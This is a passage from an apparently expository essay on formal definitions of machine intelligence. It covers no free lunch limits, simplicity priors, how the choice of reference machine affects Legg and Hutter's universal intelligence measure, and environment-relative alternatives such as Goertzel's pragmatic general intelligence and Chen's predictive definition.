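A related proof quantifies the blind spot. For any computable search method, a short program can run the method on every possible function and pick the one on which it does worst. That function's description need only be slightly longer than the method's, so the function has a definite weight under the universal prior. For a method that takes 100 bits to describe, the weight would be around 2⁻¹⁰⁰. In a space of 10³⁰ points, this guarantees only that the method needs at least about one evaluation on average, which is no restriction.

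Everitt and colleagues warn against overstating these limits. One method might have to examine half the space and another only a millionth of it, and both results would be consistent with the theorems. Prediction is also a more favourable case than search. Methods based on the universal prior are in a certain sense optimal for predicting sequences, because a predictor doesn't have to choose between learning more and trying what currently looks best. A universal measure includes both prediction and search environments. The limits on search mean that every agent will do poorly in some environments, which lowers the scores but doesn't make them equal.

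### What justifies a preference for simple environments

If equal weights are a choice, so are simplicity weights, and they need a defence too. Everitt and colleagues offer one that starts from ignorance, as the case for equal weights does. They assume that some computer program generated the problem and that nobody knows which. If a universal computer runs random coin flips as a program, any particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Functions with short programs therefore come up most often, and the resulting weights are close to those of the universal prior. Being neutral about programs leads to a preference for simplicity that being neutral about functions does not. *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) presents these as two ways of considering all possible tasks, with opposite consequences for whether general intelligence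 is possible.

Logic alone doesn't decide between equal weights and simplicity weights. But treating all functions as equally likely is a far stronger assumption than it sounds, because it rules out learning. Suppose there are a million labels, and the first half million have all been yes. Under equal weights, the next label is still as likely to be no as yes. Under simplicity weights, "all yes" has a short description, and a labeling with a single no in some unremarkable place takes about 20 more bits, so it has roughly a millionth of the weight. With half a million labels left, the pattern may well break somewhere, but the chance that it breaks at the very next label is tiny.

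Someone could object that patterns have continued in the past only by luck, and that citing their past success as evidence for the future is circular. Wolpert and Macready do say that, without prior assumptions, an algorithm's record on part of a function can't justify predictions about how it will do on the rest. The objection is hard to answer directly. Still, only someone completely certain of equal weights can keep believing in them, because enough evidence can overcome even a very small initial doubt. Suppose someone gives one chance in a million to the rule that all labels are yes, and the rest to equal weights. Under equal weights, a run of a hundred yeses is as unlikely as a hundred heads in a row, so after such a run this person should favour the rule by more than 10²⁴ to one.

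This supports a preference for environments with patterns, but not every detail of Legg and Hutter's weights. Hibbard objects that Occam's razor is a rule for preferring shorter answers, while the programs in the measure are questions. Longer programs are harder questions, so they arguably deserve more weight. Hibbard concedes that short programs are more likely to turn up by chance. In the shorter 2009 version, Hibbard says the Kolmogorov weights are meant to favour environments whose behaviour agents can learn more easily.

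Hibbard proposes a finite range of environments, written in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations. With a finite range, complex environments can weigh more than simple ones. He includes numerical operations to make the environments more like the physical world, where similar actions tend to have similar results. This seems sensible, but it makes the definition less independent of our own circumstances, and that independence made a universal definition attractive.

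Hernández-Orallo describes another option, which is to weight solutions. This approach sorts tasks by difficulty, gives equal weight to the possible solutions at each level, and then combines the results over a range of levels. It also allows some agents to be better than others in general. It avoids giving tasks a large weight merely because they are short to describe, but someone still has to choose the range of difficulties.

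### Finite energy and infinitely many tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues appeal to the no free lunch theorem and then restate the point in terms of energy. If an agent uses all of its finite energy to learn a finite set of tasks, it can reasonably be expected to do better than an agent that spreads the same amount over infinitely many, because the second agent's share for each task approaches zero. They therefore hold that no finite system can do well at everything computable.

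The argument from energy is different from the theorem and has to be justified separately, although they present it as the same idea in a different frame. The theorem doesn't take energy into account, and Wolpert and Macready explicitly leave out running time. Even an algorithm with unlimited energy would tie with all the others when all problems are weighted equally. The theorem also doesn't favour specialists overall, because losses elsewhere exactly offset a specialist's gains on its own problems.

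One assumption is that the agent divides its energy equally. It could instead give half to the most important task, a quarter to the next, an eighth to the one after that, and so on, so that every task gets something. If the weights of the tasks fall at the same rate, the first ten carry 99.9% of the total, and it hardly matters that the rest get almost no energy. A universal score also combines how well the agent would do in each environment if placed there with all its energy available, so the agent doesn't have to work in all of them at the same time. The tasks only have to share what the agent brings with it, such as its memory and the results of its training.

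Tasks that have something in common needn't each be learned separately. A pupil who memorised the product of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 would have a million facts to learn, but long multiplication takes only about a page of rules, which also cover infinitely many larger pairs. The pupil still has to work out each product, but only when it comes up.

So the argument needs something close to the theorem's assumption, though not the theorem itself. When all functions have equal weight, almost all of the weight is on functions with no pattern, so learning one doesn't help with another. An agent must memorise each one separately, and a finite memory soon runs out. When tasks share structure, an agent can handle far more of them than it could memorise separately.

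The weaker conclusion that no finite agent will do well in every computable environment still holds. For any agent with a fixed memory, infinitely many environments are too complicated to master, just as long multiplication fails when the numbers no longer fit on the paper. But a score can still rank agents that fall short of this standard.

How much shared structure helps in practice is an empirical question. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have a common structure, but add that it can hurt when tasks compete for the same capacity or require conflicting changes to the system's parameters (negative transfer). They note that some large models send each input to a specialised subset of their parameters, and take this as a sign that breadth itself depends on specialisation. Their best example of a specialist is AlphaFold, which greatly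 improved the prediction of protein structures with a design and training tailored to that task. They also cite proofs that planning problems can be intractable in the worst case, so an agent that restricts itself to certain kinds of environment can avoid computation that a fully general planner would need.

These are good reasons to build specialists for particular jobs, but they don't show that abilities must become narrower as they improve. Some old evidence does suggest such a pattern in people. Spearman found that the average correlation between test results was 0.78 in a group of low ability but only 0.47 in a group of normal ability, as if abler people relied more on separate skills. Hernández-Orallo looked for the same pattern among programs entered in a 2015 video game competition and among simple programs acting in artificial worlds, but didn't find it in either case. The data also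 didn't clearly show the opposite pattern, in which correlations rise as programs become more capable.

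## How the choice of reference machine changes the ranking

Weighting environments by simplicity allows some agents to score higher than others overall, but which ones do depends on the reference machine, which sets the language used to describe the environments. Legg and Hutter expected this choice to matter little for highly capable agents, provided that the machine is simple. But in 2015 Leike and Hutter showed that with an unlucky or adversarial choice of machine, AIXI scores close to the bottom of the scale and an agent that does nothing can score close to the top.

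### From an added constant to a multiplying factor

By the invariance theorem, if c is the length of the translation program that lets machine V imitate machine U, then

K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c

for every object x, and the same holds in the other direction with its own constant. Kolmogorov, who published the idea in 1965, doubted that anyone could choose a machine in a non-arbitrary way. But he expected reasonable candidates to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so that the complexity of a text like *War and Peace* would be well defined for practical purposes. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, are less hopeful about the size of the constant. They recall that an interpreter for a language like Pascal once fitted into several kilobytes, which suggests constants of 10,000 to 100,000 bits.

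In Legg and Hutter's formula, complexity is an exponent, so an added constant becomes a multiplying factor. A ten-bit constant changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand, and a hundred-bit constant changes it by about 10³⁰. The mathematician Leonid Levin wrote in 1977 that when complexity appears in an exponent, an acceptable constant is at most tens of bits, and ideally only a few.

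The choice of machine matters much less for prediction, because evidence corrects the weights. Suppose a change of machine makes the true rule behind a sequence 32 times less probable relative to a rival rule. Five observations that are each twice as likely under the true rule as under the rival restore the balance. More generally, the number of errors that a universal predictor makes on a computable sequence never exceeds a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity. Changing the machine therefore adds at most a fixed number of errors, however long the sequence is. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the convention that has grown out of this and follows it, accepting only those predictions of its theory that hold for every universal machine.

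An intelligence score has no such correction, because it uses the weights as they stand before the agent has observed anything. In the earlier example, three environments had complexities of 2, 3 and 6 bits. Suppose that on a second machine, the single bit 0 is a complete program for environment C. If the first bit is 1, the machine runs the rest of the program as the original machine would. On this machine, C takes one bit, and A and B each take one bit more than before.

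| Agent | Score on the original machine | Score on the second machine |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist in C | 0.016 | 0.500 |
| Generalist | 0.234 | 0.413 |
| Specialist in A | 0.250 | 0.125 |

The order is exactly reversed, although no complexity has changed by more than five bits.

### Rigging the measure

Leike and Hutter start from how few conditions a universal prior has to meet. It must give every computable environment some positive weight, the weights must add up to no more than 1, and a program must be able to approximate them from below. Anyone can therefore take a universal prior, divide all its weights by 100, add 0.99 to the weight of any one environment, and still have a universal prior.

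Suppose that AIXI, built on some ordinary machine, begins by choosing "left". The favoured environment pays nothing, ever, to an agent whose first action is "left", and pays the full reward forever to any other agent. This environment is computable even though AIXI is not, because its program only has to contain one action from a finite list. If the environment has a weight of 0.99, the scores are

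AIXI: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × (at most 1) ≤ 0.01

Any agent that starts differently: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (at least 0) ≥ 0.99

An agent that always chooses "right" and ignores its observations is in the second group. One that tosses a coin to choose its first action scores about one half. Only the last hundredth of the scale depends on the abilities that the ordinary prior was meant to reward.

This doesn't contradict the theorem that no agent scores higher than AIXI. An AIXI built on the rigged machine would avoid "left" and come first again. But AIXI is a different agent for each machine, so we can't use the theorem to choose a machine.

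The second construction keeps the measure fixed and gives AIXI a bad prior. For any computable policy, such as always pressing the same button, Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic" prior gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture of environments until the agent deviates from the policy, and then gives zero reward forever. An agent that follows the policy sees exactly what it would see in the ordinary mixture, so it never gets evidence that the penalty doesn't exist.

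The strength of the prior depends on a small number ε. With ε = 0.01, AIXI assigns 99% probability to the threatening environment for as long as it obeys. Any deviation then has an expected value of at most 0.0099, so AIXI keeps pressing the button whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. In a game that rewards each correctly predicted bit, AIXI keeps following a policy that gets only every third bit right, although random guessing would get half of them right.

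AIXI with the dogmatic prior scores arbitrarily close to the minimum on the ordinary measure if the imposed policy is bad enough. If the dogmatic prior also supplies the measure's weights, the imposed policy scores arbitrarily close to the maximum when ε is small enough. Leike and Hutter point out that "do nothing" can therefore be almost the most intelligent policy.

A third construction makes all agents tie. It applies when only the first *m* steps count and the agent has two actions, "left" and "right". The rigged machine reads the first *m* bits of its program, and each 1 swaps "left" and "right" at the corresponding step. Averaged over all programs, both actions then have the same consequences at every step, so every agent gets the same score. A universal prior can therefore produce the same tie that the no free lunch theorem derives from equal weights.

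The first trick also works on any two agents that ever act differently in the same situation. We can write an environment that leads both agents to that situation and then rewards what the first agent does there. A reference machine that gives this environment enough weight ranks the first agent higher, and rewarding the second agent's action instead reverses the ranking. Leike and Hutter use environments like these to prove that no policy dominates another. So if we accepted only conclusions that hold for every universal machine, as is usual elsewhere in the field, the measure would never rank one agent above another.

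These are worst cases, and Leike and Hutter themselves call the machines unnatural. The cases don't settle whether two ordinary programming languages would rank two ordinary agents differently. But a defender of the measure would need a rule that excludes the rigged machines for some reason other than disliking their rankings.

### How few bits it takes

One possible rule is to admit only machines that can easily imitate a trusted machine U, and that U can easily imitate in return. Leike and Hutter give upper bounds on the translations for two of their constructions:

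| Rigged prior | Extra bits to run U on the rigged machine | Extra bits to run the rigged machine on U |
|---|---|---|
| Dogmatic, with policy π and strength ε | −log₂ ε, rounded up | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant |
| All agents tie for *m* steps | *m* | K(U) + K(*m*) + a constant |

For the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, the first translation takes only 7 bits. Favouring the environment that punishes AIXI's first move also takes only 7 bits. The rigged machine starts by reading seven bits. If all of them are 0, it runs the rest of the program as U would. The other 127 combinations all start the favoured environment, so random bits lead to it 127 times in 128, or slightly more than 99% of the time.

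The second translation has to describe U, the policy and ε. The policy adds very few bits if it is as simple as "do nothing". U can also be small. Bauwens and colleagues mention a universal program in combinatory logic, a very sparse formal language, that takes only 425 bits. So the whole translation might take only hundreds of bits, which is about how much Kolmogorov expected reasonable machines to disagree. Making all agents tie takes more bits, since an agent that acts for a million steps would require a million bits.

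Limits on translation length exclude some bad machines. Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, describes one with a particular string of a million random bits built in. It needs one bit to imitate an ordinary machine, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate it. A dogmatic machine with a simple policy has no such imbalance, so these limits don't exclude it.

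Very tight limits on translation length would preserve some rankings. If translations take at most *c* bits each way, no environment's weight changes by more than a factor of 2^c, and no agent's score does either. An agent that scores more than 2^(2c) times as much as another on one machine must therefore also score more on the other. The required ratio is four for one-bit translations and over 16,000 for seven-bit translations. But Leike and Hutter consider it natural to choose a prior on which random play scores one half, and then no agent can score more than twice as much as random play. So even a one-bit limit wouldn't guarantee that anything beats random play on both machines.

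Leike and Hutter add that this rule only moves the problem, because someone still has to choose the trusted machine.

Requiring the reference machine to be small has similar weaknesses. It excludes a machine with a million random bits built in, but a small machine can still include an extra instruction such as "give no reward to an agent that starts with 'left'", which takes very little space. There are also several small machines to choose from. Levin proposed one in 1977, Gregory Chaitin built one from the programming language LISP, and John Tromp used combinatory logic. The AIQ test, a practical test based on the universal measure, also uses a very small language. Bauwens and colleagues would like everyone to agree on one machine, since "x is simpler than y" would then have a definite meaning. They report that nobody else seems to have made essential use of Levin's machine or Chaitin's.

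### The search for a natural machine

Müller tried to identify natural reference machines through a process in which machines emulate each other at random. The idea is that unnatural machines, like the one with a million random bits, are hard to emulate, so the process should rarely arrive at them.

The process is a random walk over all universal computers. After reading one bit, a computer behaves like another computer, the one that treats all further input as the first would after that bit. If both possible bits lead to a universal computer, the walk picks either with equal probability, and if only one does, the walk takes it. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each computer in the long run, these shares (a "stationary distribution") would be natural weights for the computers. Averaging with these weights would give complexities that don't depend on any one computer.

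Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists. The proof constructs an endless chain of universal computers, which Müller compares to a computer virus. Each computer is a slightly modified copy of the one before. The walk moves from the first to the second with probability 1/2, from the second to the third with probability 3/4, then 7/8, and so on. The product of these probabilities is about 0.29, so a walk that starts on the chain has at least this chance of following it forever and never coming back.

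A second, more general argument is that any computable way of swapping strings with one another turns each universal computer into another one. If the set contains all universal computers, the swap leaves the set unchanged, so a stationary distribution would have to give each string the same probability as the string that replaces it. Repeated swaps can turn any string into infinitely many others. All of these would need the same probability, which would have to be zero.

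Müller concludes that every attempt to eliminate the dependence on the machine must fail. The theorem covers only this random walk, so the wider conclusion relies on the view that no way of naming things is better than another. Some ways of naming are plausibly simpler than others, but we would need a reference machine to measure their simplicity.

The walk does settle into stable long-run probabilities on some restricted sets of computers. In Müller's example, every computer in the set switches to imitating one fixed universal computer whenever a certain string of bits appears in its input, so the walk keeps returning to that computer. But someone has to choose the string and the fixed computer, and other choices give other probabilities.

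One could instead average over all universal machines with weights chosen by hand. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, studies such averages for prediction and proves that they give the same class of priors as single machines. Any prior that comes from one universal machine, even a rigged one, is also an average over all of them with suitable weights. Averaging alone therefore rules out none of these priors, and only moves the arbitrary choice from the machine to the weights. Young takes this as a partial answer about natural machines, since any subclass with better properties would have to restrict those weights.

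In Young's setting, data can make up for a poor initial choice of machine. As the predictor sees more sequences from the same source, it shifts weight towards the machines that predicted them well, and its average excess error falls to zero. For a measure of agents, we could similarly use data from our world to choose the machine. But the measure would then give more weight to environments like ours, which a universal definition was supposed to avoid.

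### Symmetry between reward and punishment

In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) propose that a good reference machine should be symmetric. They allow rewards between −1 and 1, with negative rewards serving as punishments. Every environment then has a mirror image in which each reward has the opposite sign. A machine is symmetric if an environment and its mirror image always have the same complexity.

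Such machines are easy to build from any universal machine by requiring each program to begin with one of two keywords, POS or NEG. The program runs as usual after POS, and the machine reverses the signs of the rewards after NEG. The keyword adds one bit to every program.

On a symmetric machine, an agent that ignores its rewards scores exactly zero. If it earns 0.7 in some environment by luck, it loses 0.7 in the mirror image, and the two have equal weights. An agent that mistakes rewards for punishments but otherwise acts like another agent gets that agent's score with the sign reversed. Symmetry therefore gives the scale a meaningful zero. It also prevents the simplest way of rigging the ranking. An environment that punishes "left" as a first action has a mirror image of equal weight that rewards it. The agent has seen nothing that tells them apart before its first move, so the reward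 and punishment for that move cancel out.

But a slightly more elaborate environment can still bias a symmetric measure against AIXI. Suppose AIXI goes left after a small initial reward and right after a small initial punishment. An environment could begin with a small reward, then punish "left" heavily and reward "right" just as heavily. Its mirror image would begin with a small punishment, then reward "left" and punish "right". AIXI is heavily punished in both. If this pair carries nearly all the weight, AIXI scores close to −1, and an agent that makes the opposite choices scores close to 1. Symmetry thus removes one kind of bias from the measure but leaves plenty of room for others, which is unsurprising because any machine can be made symmetric by adding a keyword.

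Alexander and Hutter also suggest a more optimistic view, in which the measure depends on the machine because there are many kinds of intelligence. One could measure chess intelligence, for example, by choosing a machine on which chess-related environments have the shortest programs. This is a reasonable use of the formula, but it no longer gives a single ranking, because whoever picks the machine decides which environments matter.

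### What is left of AIXI's optimality

Genewein and colleagues defend the universal prior as "not an arbitrary choice", because algorithmic information theory derives it from first principles. The theory gives a reason to favour short programs, but only once there is a language to write them in. Because the theory doesn't determine which language to use, the defence doesn't answer Leike and Hutter's objection.

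Researchers have also changed the agent by adding exploration, since the dogmatic prior works because AIXI never tries the forbidden action. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter describe Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whichever machine supplies its prior.

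This result doesn't depend on the reference machine, but it is a weak kind of optimality. It always compares an agent with the best it could do from its current position, so an agent that walks into a trap and then makes the best of it still qualifies, however little reward it gets there. To meet the standard in every environment, BayesExp must also take actions that it calculates will very likely lose it a great deal of reward. The guarantee concerns the long run, whereas a universal intelligence score includes the early rewards and still needs weights for the environments.

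### Comparing agents without weights

Alexander's alternative, a vote among the environments, needs no weights. But if the number of environments is finite, Arrow's impossibility theorem rules out a fair vote among three or more candidates, which here are "A is more intelligent", "B is more intelligent" and "they are equal". A fair rule should respect unanimous preferences, and its ranking of two candidates should depend only on how the voters rank those two. Arrow proved that only a dictatorship, in which one voter always decides, meets both conditions. Here that would mean measuring intelligence by performance in a single environment.

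Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann proved in 1972 that other rules exist when there are infinitely many voters. Each corresponds to a free ultrafilter, which is a list of winning blocs. Exactly one of any bloc and its complement wins, and no single voter is a winning bloc. Any bloc that contains a winning bloc also wins, and so does the overlap of two winning blocs.

These rules have no reference machine, but they require choosing a free ultrafilter, which is equally arbitrary. Number the environments, and suppose one agent does better in all the even-numbered ones and another in all the odd-numbered ones. Some free ultrafilters count the even numbers as the winning bloc, and others count the odd numbers. When every computable environment has a vote, the same problem arises for any two agents that ever act differently in the same situation. Infinitely many environments reward the first agent's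 choice and infinitely many reward the second's, because irrelevant details can be varied endlessly. Any infinite set is a winning bloc in some free ultrafilter, so some ultrafilter ranks the first agent higher and another ranks the second higher.

This is the same freedom that Leike and Hutter found in the choice of machine, and in one respect it is worse. Under a free ultrafilter, the results from any finite number of environments have no effect on the outcome, so a tester could run a million environments and still have no evidence about which agent is more intelligent. Under Legg and Hutter's measure, each environment tested at least narrows the range of possible scores.

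### The charge of dualism

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, sees Leike and Hutter's results as the result of a deeper mistake called "computational dualism". Descartes thought that mind and body were separate substances, and Bennett argues that AI researchers have replaced them with software and hardware. In Bennett's informal notation, an interpreter f₂ turns software f₁ into behaviour, which succeeds or fails in a world f₃. Success depends on f₃(f₂(f₁)), so a claim about the intelligence of f₁ alone is subjective.

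This is true of a program's source code. The same chess program can win on a fast computer, lose on time on a slow one, and do nothing on a machine built for another language. But universal intelligence measures an agent's behaviour, which already reflects any hardware it runs on. The reference machine sets the weights of the environments and doesn't run the agent. It affects behaviour only for agents such as AIXI that use it for their own prior. Even if a tester scored a complete robot, including its body and processor, whether it ranked above another robot could still depend on the reference machine. The objection therefore identifies a real problem with rating software, but it is not the problem that Leike and Hutter found.

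Bennett's alternative treats the agent, its body and its surroundings as a single system. A task consists of inputs and their correct outputs, and a finite vocabulary determines which facts about the system can appear in it. Bennett defines intelligence as the ability to generalise from few examples, and holds that the best way to do this is to choose the "weakest" rule that fits them, meaning the one that rules out the fewest possibilities. This replaces the preference for short rules, whose length depends on the language used to write them.

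The result assumes that all tasks in the vocabulary are equally likely, because, Bennett argues, any other distribution would imply that the environment favors some goals over others. But equal weights depend on what one counts, as they did with functions and programs, and a different vocabulary gives a different set of tasks to count. Bennett does offer a way to compare vocabularies for a given task, by how weak a rule each one allows that still gets the task right. By this standard, the best vocabulary contains every possible fact about the world, and Bennett acknowledges that no system we can build could use it.

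## Definitions that tie intelligence to an agent's environment

The mathematics of universal intelligence does not determine which environments should count most. Some researchers therefore call an agent intelligent only relative to a stated range of environments. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) includes a definition in which an intelligent agent does what is "appropriate for its circumstances and its goal".

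### One formula, many weightings

Most such definitions fit a single formula:

I(π, w) = Σ w(μ) · V(π, μ)

As before, V(π, μ) is agent π's expected total reward in environment μ. The weights w(μ) can now be any non-negative numbers that add up to at most 1. The formula gives Legg and Hutter's score if w(μ) = 2^(−K(μ)), and it measures skill at chess if chess has all the weight. Schaul and colleagues note that the formula still works as a measure of intelligence over a smaller set of environments.

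The universal measure is therefore one special case, in which every computable environment gets some weight. An environment-relative definition can give most of them zero weight, so a fish's score need not drop because it can't climb.

Majumdar (2026, *The Relativity of AGI*) adds a budget to the formula, with limits on computing, memory, practice, time and tool use. Majumdar argues that calling a system an artificial general intelligence without naming a task distribution and a budget is undefined rather than false. This is a fair objection to anyone who calls a system general because of its average score on a benchmark without explaining why that mix of tasks is the right one, but not to Legg and Hutter's measure, which includes a distribution.

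### Goertzel's pragmatic general intelligence

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wanted a definition closer to the intelligence of people and working AI systems, which are partly universal and partly specialised. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, calls it "pragmatic general intelligence". A later overview, Goertzel's *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), gives the formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

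Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · τ(g, μ, T) · V(π, μ, g, T)

The sum runs over environments μ, goals g and periods of time T. A goal is a rule that turns what has happened so far into rewards, so one environment can be paired with many goals. Each environment has weight ν, and each goal has weight γ within that environment. The factor τ is 1 if T is a sensible period for judging the goal and 0 otherwise.

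The weights can reflect how likely the agent is to meet each environment and goal, though the formula doesn't require this. Suppose a household robot spends 70% of its time in the kitchen, where 80% of its jobs are cleaning and 20% are cooking, and 30% of its time in the garden. If it scores 0.9 at cleaning, 0.1 at cooking and 0.5 in the garden, its total is (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9) + (0.7 × 0.2 × 0.1) + (0.3 × 0.5), or about 0.67. The same robot would score 0.26 in a restaurant kitchen where 80% of the jobs are cooking and 20% are cleaning.

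Goertzel's "efficient" version divides each achievement by the computing resources it took, so it can rank an agent that achieves little above one that achieves much more. An agent that achieves 0.9 with nine units of computing gets 0.1, while one that achieves 0.01 with a hundredth of a unit gets 1. Goertzel also mentions treating achievement and resource use as separate objectives, which avoids this problem but doesn't give a single score.

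A separate measure, intellectual breadth, describes how evenly an agent's success is spread. One multiplies the agent's efficiency-adjusted success in each context by the weight of the context, converts the results into shares p that add up to 1, and takes their entropy:

breadth = −Σ p · log₂ p

With four equally weighted contexts and equal costs, an agent that succeeds in only one has a breadth of 0 bits, and an agent that scores 0.5 in all four has 2 bits. An agent that scores 0.01 in all four also has 2 bits, because breadth ignores the level of success. Hernández-Orallo likewise distinguishes generality from ability, and observes that an agent that does terribly at every task would count as completely general.

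Breadth also depends on how the tester divides up contexts. If the tester counts chess with wooden pieces and chess with plastic pieces as two contexts, the breadth of a program that plays only chess rises from 0 bits to 1.

### A different world for each species

Another reason to doubt that one range of environments suits every agent is that each species perceives only part of its surroundings. The world as a particular animal perceives it is called its *Umwelt*. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) gives a physical reason to expect such limits in machines too. An agent with finite memory, computing power and bandwidth cannot copy the world, so it has to build a simpler model.

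In *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Gamez (2021) imagines a person, a dog and a small robot in the same room. The robot has only ultrasonic distance sensors, so it perceives the room as a flat plan of whatever stands at its own height. The dog has a three-dimensional map of smells and limited colour vision. The person can recognise a pattern of colours on the wall as a map at a glance. It would make no sense to judge the person by how well they predict smells, or the dog by colours it can't see.

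Gamez measures how well an agent predicts its own future internal states, including the signals from its senses. For each state of the environment that the agent can distinguish, Gamez compares the predicted probabilities with the observed ones and scores the match between 0 and 1. Simpler predictions count for less toward the total. Gamez (2025), in *P*, reports experiments with a simple agent exploring mazes and with predictions about time-series data.

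Gamez accepts that the result is "relative to a set of environments". The alternative, a single test battery for all species, looks unpromising because a fair comparison of people and pigeons would arguably have to include long-distance navigation, and each further species would add a test of its own speciality.

Gamez prefers prediction to reward partly because rewards depend on strength as well as intelligence. If two agents work out the same plan for moving a heavy rock, only the stronger one gets the reward. But the prediction measure has a similar problem, because Gamez says that systems with richer senses will score higher. When a ball bounces around the room, the person and the dog can follow it, while the robot detects it only occasionally and can hardly predict it.

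Evaluators, like the agents they test, have an umwelt, the world as they perceive it. *Inferential Proximity and Efficient Evaluation of Intelligence* argues that an evaluation becomes less reliable as the evaluator and the system differ more in how they sense and interpret things.

### Chen's alternative: prediction and benefit

In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) groups Legg and Hutter's definition with environment-relative ones as definitions based on adaptation to environments. Chen judges them by four criteria that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed for replacing a vague concept with a precise one: similarity to the ordinary concept, exactness, fruitfulness for science, and simplicity. Carnap held that such a replacement can be more or less satisfactory, but not true or false.

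Chen finds these definitions simple, and exact enough for some comparisons. For example, one could train a person and a program to recognise faces in Japan, then test both in Kenya. The definitions do worse on fruitfulness, because a single score would require adding up results over all umwelts, and nobody can list them all.

The most serious complaint about these definitions is that they make intelligence too similar to adaptation. Bacteria adapt, some viruses infect several host species, and tardigrades survive freezing and extreme pressure, yet few people would call any of them intelligent. Chen adds that requiring success in diverse environments doesn't exclude them.

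The tardigrade is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because the formula treats an agent only as a rule for choosing actions. A tardigrade's body would presumably survive freezing even if its choices were random, so its actual choices earn it no higher score for surviving. Chen's other example, a jumping spider that hunts different prey with different movements, is harder to dismiss, but it is also less clear that the spider lacks intelligence. Some biologists would welcome a definition with such a wide scope. In *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) treat biological intelligence as efficient search through one problem space at a time, and attribute it to far more than animals with brains.

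Chen's own proposal, the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". Prediction can be spontaneous, as in planning a route in advance, or reactive, as in dodging a truck. Chen calls the ability to benefit "gainability", which consists of thinking of possible actions and judging which outcome would be best. If two people are equally sure that it will rain but only one takes an umbrella, they can differ in intelligence under Chen's definition, but not under one based on prediction alone. Chen's definition also excludes a weather forecasting system that gains nothing from its forecasts.

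This is a useful account of what an intelligent agent does, but someone still has to decide which predictions count and how much weight each gets. Nobody can list all possible predictions, just as nobody can list all umwelts. Someone also has to choose how to judge benefit. Chen accepts that benefit depends partly on the agent's own values, so an agent with very modest goals will benefit easily. Chen also describes current AI as mainly reactive, which fits an image classifier much better than an agent that plans and revises its work over many steps.

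### Hard cases

Chen illustrates how intelligence varies with the umwelt through a history teacher who discusses the French Revolution well but may be lost when a pupil asks about magnetism. If each environment is a single question, the formula gives the teacher a high score in history and a low one in physics. But it seems wrong that someone becomes less intelligent by walking into another classroom. If the environment instead lasts a year and includes a physics textbook, the teacher may do very well, because the score then depends on learning as well as existing knowledge.

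Gamez separates the two by defining "fluid" intelligence as the rate at which an agent's predictive score changes. The drawback is that an agent that has already mastered its maze gets zero, because its score can no longer improve.

Suppose one creature lives in a dark cave and another in a meadow. Each scores 0.9 in its own environment and 0.1 in the other's. A third creature scores 0.8 in both.

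| Weight on the cave | Cave creature | Meadow creature | Third creature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

An environment-relative definition handles this case well. The weights alone determine which of the two specialists is more intelligent, and there may be no further fact to discover. The third creature scores higher than both whenever the cave has between one eighth and seven eighths of the weight. So people who disagree about the exact weights can still agree on some rankings if they state a range of acceptable weightings. Majumdar allows for such claims.

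Scoring each creature only in its own world would be less informative, because both specialists would get 0.9 even if one world were far more demanding than the other. In an extreme case, a world might contain nothing but temperature and reward keeping it at 20 degrees. A good thermostat would score close to 1 there, while a person might get bored and score slightly lower. If 1 is the maximum score, this measure would rate the thermostat about as intelligent as anything can be in that world.

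Goertzel describes intelligence informally as achieving complex goals in complex environments, which would exclude the thermostat. But the formula for pragmatic general intelligence doesn't require the weights to favour complexity, so the thermostat can get the maximum score there too. The separate measure of breadth gives the thermostat zero, because it succeeds in only one context.

The last case is an agent whose environment suddenly changes. Suppose a bird does well on an island without predators until rats arrive. If the weights simply move from the island without rats to the island with them, the bird's intelligence falls, although nothing about the bird has changed. Chen argues more generally that defining intelligence as adaptation to a given environment neglects the ability to anticipate change.

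The formula can avoid this if the environment covers the island's whole history, including the arrival of the rats. If the weighting includes many such histories, agents that notice changes and respond to them score higher. Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025), in *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, similarly connect intelligent behaviour with adaptive control in uncertain environments. But if the weighting is based only on what the agent has met so far, the ability to adapt adds nothing to its score until it is needed.

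Majumdar goes further and argues that arbitrarily small changes in the task distribution can destroy an agent's generality. Part of Majumdar's definition of generality is breadth, which requires an agent to succeed on all but a fixed share of tasks, say 5% by weight. The proof moves a little weight onto a task that the agent fails. But if an agent now fails on 1%, more than 4% of the total weight must move before it stops meeting the breadth requirement, so a small change can only disqualify an agent that is already close to the limit. The theorem itself covers only changes larger than the permitted share of failures, so it doesn't support the claim about arbitrarily small ones.

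### When any weighting is allowed

The thermostat illustrates a general problem with freely chosen weights. All the weight can go to an environment that rewards exactly what a given program would do anyway. A stone, for example, is perfectly intelligent relative to an environment that rewards doing nothing. Free weights therefore make a ranking even easier to rig than a free choice of reference machine does.

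Majumdar's proof that generality is relative relies on the same freedom. It puts all the weight on one task that the agent does well, so the agent counts as general. The breadth condition is meant to exclude agents that are competent in only one domain, but it can't when the distribution contains only one task.

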